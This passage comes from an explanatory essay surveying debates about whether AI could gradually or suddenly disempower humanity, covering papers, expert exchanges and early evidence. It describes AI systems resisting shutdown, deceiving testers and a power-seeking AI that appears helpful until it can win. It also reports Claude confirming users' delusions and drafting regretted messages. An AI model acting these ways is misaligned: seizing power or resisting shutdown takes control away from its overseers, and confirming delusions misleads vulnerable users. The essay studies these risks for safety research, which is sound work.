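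The outcome of resistance to disempowerment would depend largely on timing, because strikes and elections become much less effective once employers and governments no longer need people. Violent resistance can fail even before then. The British government sent troops against the Luddites and, in 1812, made breaking textile machines punishable by death. Conflict makes a smooth, gradual loss of control less likely, but a late conflict could make the loss more abrupt.

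Differences between countries could help too. Jedlička expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so a failure in one need not mean a failure everywhere. That protection would last only as long as the more cautious countries could resist economic and military pressure from the others.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that events will move too fast for societies to adapt. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, because new methods have to become useful products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work.

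Electricity did little to raise measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it often flagged sepsis only after the doctor had recognised it.

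Narayanan and Kapoor think that inequality, mass surveillance and loss of trust deserve more attention than a takeover. They say their view differs from Kasirzadeh's in two ways. Her scenario depends heavily on cyberattackers and other hostile people, while they worry about ordinary uses of AI by companies and governments. They also consider these harms extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. They give little argument for that last judgement, though the lack of an explanation for how global disruption would become permanent collapse supports it.

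They mainly recommend resilience. Governments should protect the free press, set up early warning systems and help defenders use AI to find weaknesses in software before attackers do. Filters that block fraudulent emails work whether a person or an AI wrote them. Regulators can also learn from failures. After the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, they added circuit breakers that pause trading when prices move too fast. Jedlička finds this kind of corrective feedback missing from the slow scenarios.

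Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations (nonproliferation). They think this would be very hard to enforce, and that one flaw could affect thousands of services if they all relied on the same model. Kasirzadeh also wants many separate bodies to watch for accumulating harms, as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system, but she would add central oversight of the most advanced AI. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that policymakers face a dilemma. If AI is a normal technology, making powerful models widely available would help people defend themselves, but otherwise it could release a superintelligence that nobody can control.

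In his July 2026 ICML talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but denies that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. He also said AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. AI cannot yet design and build its successor on its own, but it is already speeding up AI development. This is stronger evidence of faster invention than of faster adoption, since a hospital still has to test a tool and train its staff however quickly someone wrote the code. But AI agents that could adapt products to each customer, rewrite old software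 and run the tests would speed up parts of adoption too.

Slow adoption is a stronger argument against the risk of a sudden takeover than against the risk of accumulating harm. The perfect storm scenario takes until 2040 to develop, and gradual disempowerment could take longer. The extra time helps only if institutions use it to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that regulators have been slow to act on social media, partly because it is hard to prove which harms the products caused. Accumulating harms from AI could be equally hard to trace.

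### Disempowerment spirals

A society that has time to respond to a threat can still lose the ability to do so. *Disempowerment spirals* (2025), by Raymond Douglas (who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*) and Owen Cotton-Barratt, describes cases where a threat weakens its victim's ability to respond to it. For example, an organised crime group might take over a city by intimidating witnesses and bribing the police, with each success making the next one easier.

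Douglas and Cotton-Barratt distinguish three abilities that a group needs to respond to a problem. It has to notice the problem and work out what to do, have the means to act, and get its members to cooperate. The perfect storm damages all three. Fake news and forged messages make it harder to know what is happening, cyberattacks destroy the means to act, and distrust prevents cooperation. The damage is often so general that a different threat destroys the group, as when HIV weakens the immune system and people die of infections that a healthy body would have fought off.

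A spiral usually becomes impossible to stop well before its worst effects arrive. Someone in a cult, for example, may still have a job and savings when they become too isolated to leave. Douglas and Cotton-Barratt conclude that people should spend less effort imagining the final stage of a catastrophe and more containing problems while this is still easy.

They suspect that most existential risks would take this form but admit they have no rigorous argument for it. The idea is also so broad that it fits almost any defeat in hindsight, since losers nearly always become weaker as they lose. To make predictions with it, researchers would have to measure whether a society's ability to respond was falling.

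Spirals connect slow harms with sudden takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki define a gap between what AI can do and what people can control:

*G*(*t*) = *C*_AI(*t*) − *C*_control(*t*),

where *C*_AI is the capability of AI systems at time *t* and *C*_control is society's ability to understand, restrict and stop them. They stress that nobody has a common scale for the two quantities, so any numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that AI capability starts at 50 and rises by 5 a year, while control stays at 100. AI catches up after ten years. If control also falls by 5 a year, AI catches up after five, when its capability is only 75. The takeover might last an afternoon and look like the result of a sudden advance in AI, but half of the change would have come from people's own decline.

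The Spanish conquest of Peru followed a similar pattern. An epidemic, probably smallpox, had killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac, and two of his sons had fought a civil war over the succession. The war was barely over when Francisco Pizarro captured the winner, Atahualpa, in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. But the Spanish needed many local allies and another 40 years to defeat the last Inca state. Earlier losses can make power much easier to seize without making it equally easy to keep.

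Bales concludes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. A spiral of accumulating harms reduces how capable an AI system must be to take control at first, but does less to reduce how capable it must be to prevent people anywhere from ever regaining control.

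An AI system planning a takeover would also have reasons not to start a spiral of harms. Visible harm tends to provoke a strong response, as the September 11 attacks did in airport security, so the system might do better to appear helpful until it could win quickly. It would also need working power stations and chip factories, unless it could replace them. The early damage is therefore more likely to come from careless companies, hostile states or criminals, and a power-seeking system could wait for that damage to occur, like the influence-seeking systems in Christiano's scenario. The danger would be greatest when society was too weak to resist but its infrastructure still worked.

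People might not recognise that period, because institutions can lose abilities they rarely use without noticing. A power company may believe that its staff can still run the grid by hand until they have to try. Regular exercises in which hospitals, power companies and government offices work without their AI systems would show how much ability they still had while there was time to rebuild it.

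## Would aligned AI keep humans in control?

Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could lose control of its future even if developers solved intent alignment and every AI system did what its operator wanted. Their reason is that the harm they describe comes from whole societies rather than from disobedient AI systems. Their main critics reply that if AI were really aligned, some people would stay in control, though perhaps only a small group.

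### Whose AI, and whose control?

An operator can be a person, a company or a state, and in principle AI could serve humanity as a whole.

| AI aligned to | What alignment would provide | How people could still lose control |
|---|---|---|
| An individual | A capable and loyal agent for that person | Individuals compete and cannot agree on limits, and the poor can afford only weak agents |
| A company | Effective pursuit of the company's aims | Those aims may leave out customers, staff and even directors |
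| A state | Loyal officials and soldiers | The state stops needing its citizens, or its leaders can no longer redirect it |
| Humanity as a whole | The future that people would choose together | People choose to give up control, or someone misjudges what humanity wants |

Kulveit calls an AI system aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between the developer's wishes without making terrible mistakes. This is close to intent alignment. He accepts that gradual disempowerment would not happen if alignment instead meant carrying out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The first sense is the one that matters here, because nobody knows how to work out humanity's extrapolated wishes.

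"Losing control" is ambiguous too. Bales separates three kinds of disempowerment. Domination means AI systems have illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means people lose the ability to build good lives, for example because they cannot get food or shelter. Disenfranchisement means humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. Humanity could be disenfranchised without being dominated or incapacitated. In one of his examples, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and govern themselves well while AI systems run the rest of the galaxy.

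Bales also finds a mistake in the simplest argument that powerful AI would disempower people. Gaining illegitimate power *over* others always disempowers them, but the power *to* do things can grow for everyone at once. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and the patients benefit too. A far more capable AI therefore takes nothing from people unless it gains or uses its abilities at their expense, for instance by acquiring land they need. Bales is writing about AI that seeks power for itself, but his distinction also applies to aligned AI, which increases what its operator can do. Whether other people lose depends on how the operator uses that added ability.

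The economist Tyler Cowen has asked when humans were ever in control. No person or committee steers civilisation, and even a large majority of citizens cannot quickly get one data centre closed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, answers that human decisions have still been the main influence on events, even if some people's counted more than others'. When an institution failed people badly enough, they could eventually change or replace it. That ability is a better standard for human control than perfect collective control, which nobody has ever had. This standard also allows for a future in which only a few people keep that ability.

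### Davidson's objection and Kulveit's reply

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that the convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment argument either rely on misaligned AI or leave a small group of humans in power. He asks how the process could disempower the few dozen people running the countries and companies that lead in AI. They could ask truthful and extremely capable AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and they would have strong selfish reasons to act on the answer. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite solving technical alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

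Davidson also doubts that AI could remain mildly misaligned for long. A gradual process would take years, during which people could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. Systems that did this well enough would make their successors better still, while any misaligned enough to sabotage the work would be the power-seeking AI of the standard argument. He concedes that something in between could persist, such as systems that want approval for their work but do not care whether it is right.

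Kulveit replies that Davidson misunderstands institutions. He expects a government's AI to be aligned to the government and a company's AI to the company, rather than to whoever is nominally in charge. He thinks a president or chief executive often serves the institution more than they control it. If the American government's AI systems served the state rather than the president, people would end up approving decisions they had no real power to change. If the systems served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, which officials and citizens would fight to prevent.

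Davidson asked in response why the people in office would not foresee this and change the systems' goals. Davidson also asked why an AI system that really served the state would not pursue the state's formal purposes, which include protecting its people.

Changing an institution's goals is harder than changing one's own. A president cannot simply order the tax office to ignore the law, and most people are glad of this. If the office ran on AI that followed the law, the rule that protected citizens from a would-be dictator would also stop an honest president from correcting a bad policy quickly. A legislature could still change the law. Kulveit's reply therefore shows that no single person might be able to steer an institution, but it does not show that people acting together could not.

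Another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* suggested a simpler way for leaders to give up control. They might accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI does as it pleases. Anyone who refused would have to compete with those who accepted. This answers Davidson's challenge more directly, because the leaders understand what they are doing and their AI obeys them throughout. They don't care much about what happens after they die. The scenario requires almost all leaders to be that short-sighted, since one who wanted to pass power on to other humans could leave instructions to do so.

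The two sides also disagree about whether people could live off their investments. Davidson expects people to have AI systems that invest for them, as venture capitalists do now. A reply on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that most Americans and Canadians then had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. It added that losing one's savings is much worse for someone who cannot earn a wage. Davidson answered that such restrictions concentrate wealth among the humans allowed to invest rather than transferring it to AI.

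### Concentration of power

If Davidson is right, total human disempowerment is unlikely, but most people could still lose nearly all their influence. A group could use AI to carry out a coup, or the owners of AI could leave competition unchecked and find that everyone else had become powerless. Davidson considers the second route an original contribution of *Gradual Disempowerment* because it leads to extreme inequality of power without anyone trying to seize it.

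Intent alignment does not prevent either one, and perfectly obedient automated forces could even help a coup succeed. Designers could build them to refuse unlawful orders, but *The many paths to permanent disempowerment*, a 2025 project from a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes how a ruler could first rewrite the law to keep himself in power. Machines that followed the law would then enforce it.

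A dictatorship enforced by AI could be permanent. A dictator's death often gives opponents an opening, but AI could keep enforcing his wishes after he died. This would fit Ord's description of an unrecoverable dystopia, even though some humans would still be in control. Davidson's argument therefore changes the kind of catastrophe people should expect from aligned AI more than it reduces the danger to ordinary citizens.

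### How kings lost power

Kulveit uses the British monarchy to show how formal power can stop being real. The tax office, still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from officials who collected customs in the thirteenth century. The king then had a lot of say in what they collected and could spend the money, but today's king has no such say.

One critic objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I tried to govern against Parliament's wishes, which led to a civil war and his execution in 1649. James II lost the throne in 1688 to William of Orange, who accepted tighter limits on his power. Louis XVI was executed in 1793. Later British monarchs gave up their remaining power peacefully, but they knew what had happened to the others. On this reading, the equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover in some countries followed by surrender in the rest, which is much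 closer to the standard argument.

Others in the discussion gave less violent explanations. Medieval kings were useful to the nobles because a royal court could settle their disputes, but kings became less useful as they gathered more power for themselves. Ideas also mattered. Most of the best writers were not kings or great nobles, and the French court read Voltaire because hardly anyone on its own side was as witty. AI could similarly produce the most persuasive arguments for giving power to AI. But wit was scarce in the eighteenth century, and advanced AI would make it abundant. Even if defenders of human control paid for only 1 per cent of what people read and watched, their material might be about as engaging as everyone else's.

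The critic is right about how the decline began, but the later part fits Kulveit's account better. No British monarch has refused to approve an act of Parliament since 1708, and after three centuries of disuse that power is hard to revive, even though no law has abolished it. A board that never overruled its AI could lose its authority in the same way. However, the power that kings lost went to other people, who wanted it and organised to take it. If every AI system did what its operator wanted, the rivals of today's leaders would also be human. The history is evidence that leaders can lose power to other people, but it does not show that everyone could lose power without anyone in particular gaining it.

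### Krueger's two teams

David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, used a simple model to explain to Ryan Greenblatt why he thinks competition would remove people from power. Two teams, A and B, each consist of humans and AI, with the humans in charge at the start. At the end of a week, only the more powerful team survives. A's humans tell their AI to gain as much power for A as it can. B's humans want the same for B, but only if they are certain to stay in charge. Krueger predicts that A will survive and that its humans will no longer be in power.

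Greenblatt asked why only one team in the model should survive, since a small disadvantage would then make B lose everything. To make the outcome less sensitive to such a disadvantage, he gave B a random head start, with every value between minus 3 and plus 3 months equally likely. He also changed B's instructions so that the humans in B ask the AI to make *them* as powerful as possible on average.

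If alignment is solved, B's AI can do everything that A's AI does. It can build the same factories and make the same deals while still letting the humans decide how the resources are eventually used and using a tiny part of them to keep the humans alive. B loses almost nothing through these concessions, so even in a winner-takes-all contest it wins almost half the time.

If alignment is not solved, B has to spend time on it. Greenblatt supposes that one month of extra work gives B a 50 per cent chance of success. B then wins the race only if its head start was more than one month, which is true of 2 of the 6 months in the range. The chance that B wins with its humans in charge is

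2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6.

This is a third of B's original chance. In another sixth of cases, B wins the race using AI it failed to align, and A wins in the remaining two thirds. Greenblatt concludes that the main problem in this version is a failure of alignment, made worse by a rival that does not care about keeping control, and that "gradual disempowerment" describes it poorly.

Another participant compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. One employs a person for $5,000 and five AI workers for $1,000 each. The other employs ten AI workers, so it gets more done and attracts the investors. Greenblatt accepted that people might lose their jobs quickly this way. But the investors can still be human. The example shows that employing people is expensive, whereas B's strategy only requires the AI to obey them. Greenblatt added that feeding everyone on Earth now costs about 1 per cent of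 world output, and that this share would fall as the economy grew, but he does not think the typical person should find this reassuring.

### One payment or a permanent tax

Greenblatt thinks that he and Krueger disagree mainly about the alignment tax, the competitive disadvantage of keeping AI aligned or under human control. Greenblatt expects a one-time tax, because once people have built AI systems that are really trying to keep them in power, those systems can take over the work of aligning their successors. Krueger expects the tax to continue.

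Krueger's reason is that people would face the same choice with every new generation of AI. An intent-aligned system might tell its operators that it could build a successor with a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, and that they would beat their rivals if it was. The operators might say yes, but if they took that gamble ten times, the chance that every successor was aligned would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Krueger also distinguishes between having an aligned system and knowing that it is aligned. Good evidence of alignment would be expensive, and people who deployed a new system because it seemed fine would get ahead of those who waited for proof.

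Greenblatt's own model shows how much depends on this. Suppose that each of *k* generations costs B another month and again has a 50 per cent chance of success. B's chance of winning with its humans in charge becomes

(3 − *k*)/6 × (1/2)^*k*.

This is 1/6 for one generation, 1/24 for two and zero for three, because by then B has used up its largest possible head start.

The same is true when both teams can survive. Suppose A and B start out equal. In the middle column below, B loses 20 per cent of its resources at the start and then grows as fast as A. In the right-hand column, B loses nothing at the start but falls behind A by 1 per cent every month.

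| Time | B's share after one loss of 20% | B's share if it loses 1% a month |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 44% | 50% |
| 1 year | 44% | 47% |
| 5 years | 44% | 35% |
| 10 years | 44% | 23% |
| 50 years | 44% | 0.2% |

In the long run, a small disadvantage that never ends would hurt B more than a large one-time setback. But the disadvantage might end. If A and B reached the limits of what any technology could do, there would be no new generations of AI to align, and B might stop falling behind while it still had a sizeable share.

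The size of the alignment tax is unknown. The AI safety researcher Vivek Hebbar treats an increase in computing power of between 1 per cent and a hundredfold as a tax. If aligned AI needed a larger increase, he would say that alignment was still unsolved. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that some techniques could make AI both safer and more capable, so developers would adopt them out of self-interest. This is plausible for faults that annoy customers, since an assistant that ignores its instructions is both less useful and less safe. It's less plausible for human oversight, because a rival could save time by skipping it.

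Krueger seems right that checking would have to be repeated for as long as people kept building very different systems. Greenblatt has the better argument if alignment is fully solved and people know it, because the assumption that every AI system is aligned, taken literally, removes most of the alignment tax. Krueger thinks the more realistic case is one in which alignment works fairly well and companies can still gain by being less careful.

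### The strategy-stealing assumption

Greenblatt's claim that B's AI can copy whatever A's AI does is an example of a more general idea. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano imagines that unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 per cent. One might hope that humans would then decide how to use at least 99 per cent of the universe's resources.

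The researcher Jessica Taylor argues for this by dividing the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AI. If each group is as good as the AI at gaining influence, all 100 players are in the same position, so each can expect 1 per cent of the influence, and the humans together can expect 99 per cent. The argument holds only if people can copy, or "steal", any strategy that the AI could use to influence the distant future.

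Some strategies available to unaligned AI are hard for humans to copy because humans have weaknesses that machines lack. Unaligned AI could start a war, release a disease or cause a famine and suffer much less from it than people would. Human groups could threaten to do the same, but carrying out the threat would endanger them too.

A machine that cares only about the distant future could invest everything it had, but people want to spend some of their resources on living well now. Unlike the machine, people are also still deciding what they want, so an AI that serves them has to gain influence that they could later use for many different purposes. Christiano assumes that plans for reaching a particular goal can be turned into plans for gaining this more flexible influence.

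Human supervision could be a further handicap. Christiano gives the example of an AI that argues for a particular particle accelerator design using physics that nobody can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see whether it works, or reject every plan they do not understand and give up many good ones.

If every AI were aligned, people would not have to compete with unaligned AI, and threats of war or disease would come from other people. The assumption would then suggest that groups who wanted to stay in control could keep roughly their initial share of influence. This would benefit a government or a wealthy investor. But a worker whose only asset was the ability to work would start with almost no influence, and copying the strategies of the rich would not give them a larger share.

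### AI that accepts shutdown

Even if people cannot follow everything their AI does, they might feel safe as long as they could turn it off. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* examines whether an off switch would be enough. It assumes that developers know how to build powerful AI that shuts down when asked, does not try to prevent shutdown, and does at least roughly what people want. Even this would be a considerable achievement, because under some innocent-looking conditions an agent will often have reason to prevent people from pressing its shutdown button, or to make them press it. The paper then describes eight ways people could permanently lose their influence anyway.

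In some scenarios, people give up the ability to shut AI systems down. They might come to believe that AI systems have moral rights, or feel that shutting down an AI companion would be like killing a friend. A government might remove an off switch because it feared that hackers would use it. The law might give AI systems a right not to be shut down, and a constitution could make that right very hard to repeal.

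In other cases, people can still shut AI down but are afraid to. If AI ran the hospitals, the banks and the food supply, shutting it down could kill millions. A company that shut down its AI to correct a fault would lose ground to competitors that kept theirs running, so the boards that survived would be those that never used their veto. All the boards might prefer that everyone used it, but each would gain most if the others did so first.

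A few of the pathways reintroduce misaligned AI. Competition might lead someone to build a system that resists shutdown, or the systems that happened to interfere most with shutdown might spread because they stayed in use longest. These fears are reasonable, and the project assumes only that a solution exists, not that everyone uses it. But they are not evidence that people could lose control if every AI system accepted shutdown. The pathways relevant to that question are those in which people give up the off switch or would lose too much by using it, and these depend on whether people can coordinate.

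*The many paths to permanent disempowerment* suggests the veto may be a prisoner's dilemma that people play only once. Davidson thinks leaders would play it repeatedly, which makes cooperation much easier. For example, in the game between companies X and Y, each company decides whether its board should keep supervising its AI. Each gets 3 per round if both supervise and 2 if neither does, and a company that stops while the other continues gets 4. Suppose there is a probability *d* of another round after each one, and each company supervises until the other stops. Supervising is then worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total, and stopping is worth 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*), so supervising is at least as good if *d* is 1/2 or more.

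Leaders who expected to deal with one another for decades could therefore cooperate out of self-interest alone, if they could see when someone cheated. If a few months without supervision could give one side a permanent victory, *d* would be small and cooperation would fail. Fast progress in AI makes such a victory more likely, so slowing that progress would help even if every system were already aligned.

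### Corrigibility as a remedy

Some researchers think corrigibility, a stronger property than accepting shutdown, would solve the problem. A corrigible AI lets people correct it and, in the strongest sense of the term, acts as part of its user rather than as a separate agent. One of these researchers compares having such an AI to having prosthetic legs rather than being carried in a sedan chair. People with corrigible AI would become more capable themselves, so they would have no reason to fall behind. Greenblatt agrees that this would prevent gradual disempowerment if everyone had such AI to represent their interests and look after their property.

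One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that even a perfectly faithful representative for every person might not solve problems that people have to solve together. For example, several small states in an arms race could all send brilliant AI diplomats to negotiate. The diplomats might find an agreement that humans would have missed. But they might also race to be first to commit to demands they could not withdraw, and each state might fear that any compromise would slowly weaken it. The co-author was unsure, and said the answer depended on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes more intelligent.

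The co-author also compared people to monkeys in a valuable forest next to a human city, where some of the humans sincerely represent the monkeys. Other humans and organisations care only about their own growth. The representatives see what is happening but cannot generate wealth as fast as those with no monkeys to look after. Eventually even the monkeys who own shares have to sell their land, and they then spend all the money on rent.

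This comparison illustrates well how a faithful representative could fail, but it assumes that some of the powerful players do not serve any monkeys. If all AI were corrigible, every system would answer to some person. The comparison would still apply to people with no property or valuable skills, because the most powerful systems would answer to someone else.

Speed also limits corrigibility, even without competition. Unlike a prosthetic leg, which goes where its owner decides to go, an AI that works a thousand times faster than its user has to make most of its decisions without asking. The user would have to set general aims and trust the AI to interpret them. If the AI interpreted them well, the user might not mind, which raises the question of why it matters who decides.

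### Is it bad to hand decisions to AI?

Davidson objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* treats handing decisions to AI as a bad outcome in itself. He thinks humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that aligned AI could be much better in all these respects. He compares leaving important decisions to people with leaving them to a ten-year-old. He judges decisions by whether they are good for people, or are the ones people would have wanted. If AI would make better decisions, he argues, refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. Handing it over could even increase people's control in one sense, because they would get more of the results they were aiming for.

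Some philosophers think power over people can be wrong even when its results are good. As Bales explains, Philip Pettit holds that one party can dominate another merely by being able to interfere as it likes, even if it never does, as a kind master still dominates a slave. Robert Sparrow applies this idea to AI and concludes that even friendly AI would be our master. Bales points out that power over people can be legitimate, as when a basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. But humanity could not withdraw from a permanent handover of control the way a player can leave a team.

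In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett suggested that, from an impartial point of view, it might be good for humans to lose power peacefully and gradually. Groups often lose relative power as economies grow, and few people now regret that the Industrial Revolution weakened the aristocracy. The comparison is fair to the extent that those who gain power deserve it. Aristocrats lost power to people whose interests plainly mattered, but nobody knows whether AI systems have such interests, and if they don't, a civilisation run entirely for them would benefit no one.

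Mowshowitz accepts that people could plan for a future they did not control and that it might go well. But he thinks every proposal he has seen for deliberately handing control to AI would probably lead to human extinction. Losing control by accident would be worse, because nobody would have negotiated anything in return.

The strongest reason to keep humans in control is the risk of error. Davidson's argument assumes the AI is aligned, but people would have to decide whether to hand over control before they could be sure of that. Even if they were right about the AI, they might be wrong about their own values, and an AI that carried out today's instructions forever would preserve the mistake. These risks are reasons for people to keep the power to reverse decisions, but not to make every decision themselves. A surgical patient, for example, gives up control for a few hours and can choose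 another surgeon next time.

Davidson and Mowshowitz both see a role for AI in solving the problem. Davidson thinks much of the work can wait, because a gradual process would give people time to understand it and AI could help them respond. Mowshowitz thinks that asking aligned AI how to prevent disempowerment "could work", but he would not want to rely on it, and he warns that people might take irreversible steps first. A city that let AI run its hospitals could take them back if the results were bad, provided it had kept enough trained staff. Giving AI a constitutional right not to be shut down, or releasing a powerful model that anyone could copy, would be much harder to undo.

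## The evidence so far and how experts read it

People who want to prevent an existential catastrophe have to look, before one happens, for signs that an argument is right, and those signs differ from one argument to another.

| Account | What people should see beforehand | Why it could be hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned goal and takeover | AI systems that deceive testers, exceed their permissions or resist shutdown | A capable system might behave well until it could win |
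| Erratic AI | Serious accidents with no consistent aim behind them | Every technology causes some accidents |
| Competition and selection | Companies and countries that drop safeguards because their rivals do | Companies also drop safeguards that never worked |
| Gradual disempowerment | A falling share of income for workers, and governments that respond less to citizens | People could be getting richer, and both trends have other causes |
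| Accumulating harm | More fraud, cyberattacks and distrust, and slower recovery from emergencies | Society might seem healthy until a large shock |

A sign supports an account only if it would be less likely were the account wrong. In terms of odds,

odds after the sign = odds before × P(sign | account right) ÷ P(sign | account wrong).

Many of the signs in the table would be fairly likely either way, so they should change people's minds only a little. The lack of a sign can be just as uninformative, because a safe AI system would behave well and so would a dangerous one that was waiting for its chance.

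### Reliance on AI in private conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude on Anthropic's consumer website between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic when they wrote the paper. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

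They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts against their own values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered by that loss.

A transcript rarely reveals what a person values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, of three kinds:

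- Reality distortion potential: the AI could lead the person to believe something false, for example by confirming a delusion.
- Value judgement distortion potential: the person leaves moral judgements to the AI, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion potential: the person leaves decisions or actions that involve their values to the AI, such as what to write to that partner.

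One AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each scale. It also checked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
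| Severe potential of the other two kinds | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each |
| Signs of actual reality distortion | 0.048% |
| Signs of actual action distortion | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as a user in acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |

In some of the worst conversations, Claude agreed with users that the security services were following them. In others, users sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most users who acted on false beliefs expressed no regret and seemed to still hold them.

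These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. Sharma and colleagues think the figures for actual harm are probably too low, because many people who regret following advice never go back to tell the chatbot. But the figures could be too high. The model that rated the conversations came within one level of a human's rating more than 95 per cent of the time, but that counts "severe" as a match for "moderate". Severe cases are so rare that if the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, false alarms would make up about two-thirds of the severe reality distortion cases. There is also no comparison group, and some of these users might have reached the same beliefs through a friend or an online forum.

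The researchers also studied conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, though different people may have started leaving ratings. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to others. This fits Christiano's scenario about measurement quite well, because a thumbs-up is easy to measure, and a company that trained its AI to earn more of them could make the AI worse at helping people think for themselves.

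None of this measures people's influence over society. Under the researchers' definition, even a prisoner can be situationally empowered if they understand their circumstances and act on their own values within them. A country's population could therefore score perfectly on all three scales while having no say in how the country was run. People can also score poorly and keep their influence. For example, a woman whom a chatbot has misled about her husband still has a vote and an employer who needs her.

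Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection. Before AI replaces people at work, people who use AI may outcompete people who do not. If what those users produce no longer reflects their own values, a growing share of the economy's work will drift away from what people want. So far, however, the pattern is strongest outside work. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all conversations. This is only weak evidence against the connection, because the study left out business accounts and its scales would not detect a programmer handing over decisions that seemed purely technical.

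### Work and income in the United States

If companies no longer needed people, that should eventually show up in employment and pay. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that in the third quarter of 2026, 53 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it every day. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) reported that unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November, which is low by historical standards, though hiring had stalled and the number of jobs fell by 6,000.

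Employees' share of income is the figure that best fits gradual disempowerment. Pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, the International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). That put 2026 on course to be the first year below 50 per cent since records began in 1929.

Gross domestic income is all the income from production in the country. Besides pay, it includes profits, rent, interest, taxes on production and imports, and an allowance for equipment wearing out. Employees' share can therefore fall for several reasons unrelated to AI doing their jobs. It was already falling decades before language models came into use, and economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the market power of large companies. Higher tariffs would also reduce employees' share, since tariff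 revenue counts as part of the total.

The AI boom could lower the share even if AI replaced nobody. Data centres contain expensive chips that lose their value within a few years, which increases the allowance for worn-out equipment. The companies that sell those chips have also made very large profits.

Suppose, for illustration, that a fall like this was 90 per cent likely if gradual disempowerment was under way and 60 per cent likely if it was not. Someone who had thought there was a 20 per cent chance that it was under way should raise that estimate to about 27 per cent. The fall is worth taking seriously, but it is far from proof that AI is pushing people out of the economy.

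Layoffs provide more direct evidence, though companies may blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers typically lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. Goldman Sachs also estimated that data centres had raised construction employment 319,000 jobs above trend. So AI currently creates some demand for human labour as well as removing some.

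Low unemployment means that companies still need people, so most workers keep the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose. It is weak evidence about the next decade, because their argument is about AI that can do almost any job more cheaply than a person. Unemployment statistics also don't measure political influence. In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud said that one of his co-authors was working on a "Gradual Disempowerment Index", but he thought it would be very hard to define what a group of people wants and measure how much of that they get.

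### Two experiments on persuasion

Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to gain influence over culture and politics. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debating champions. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

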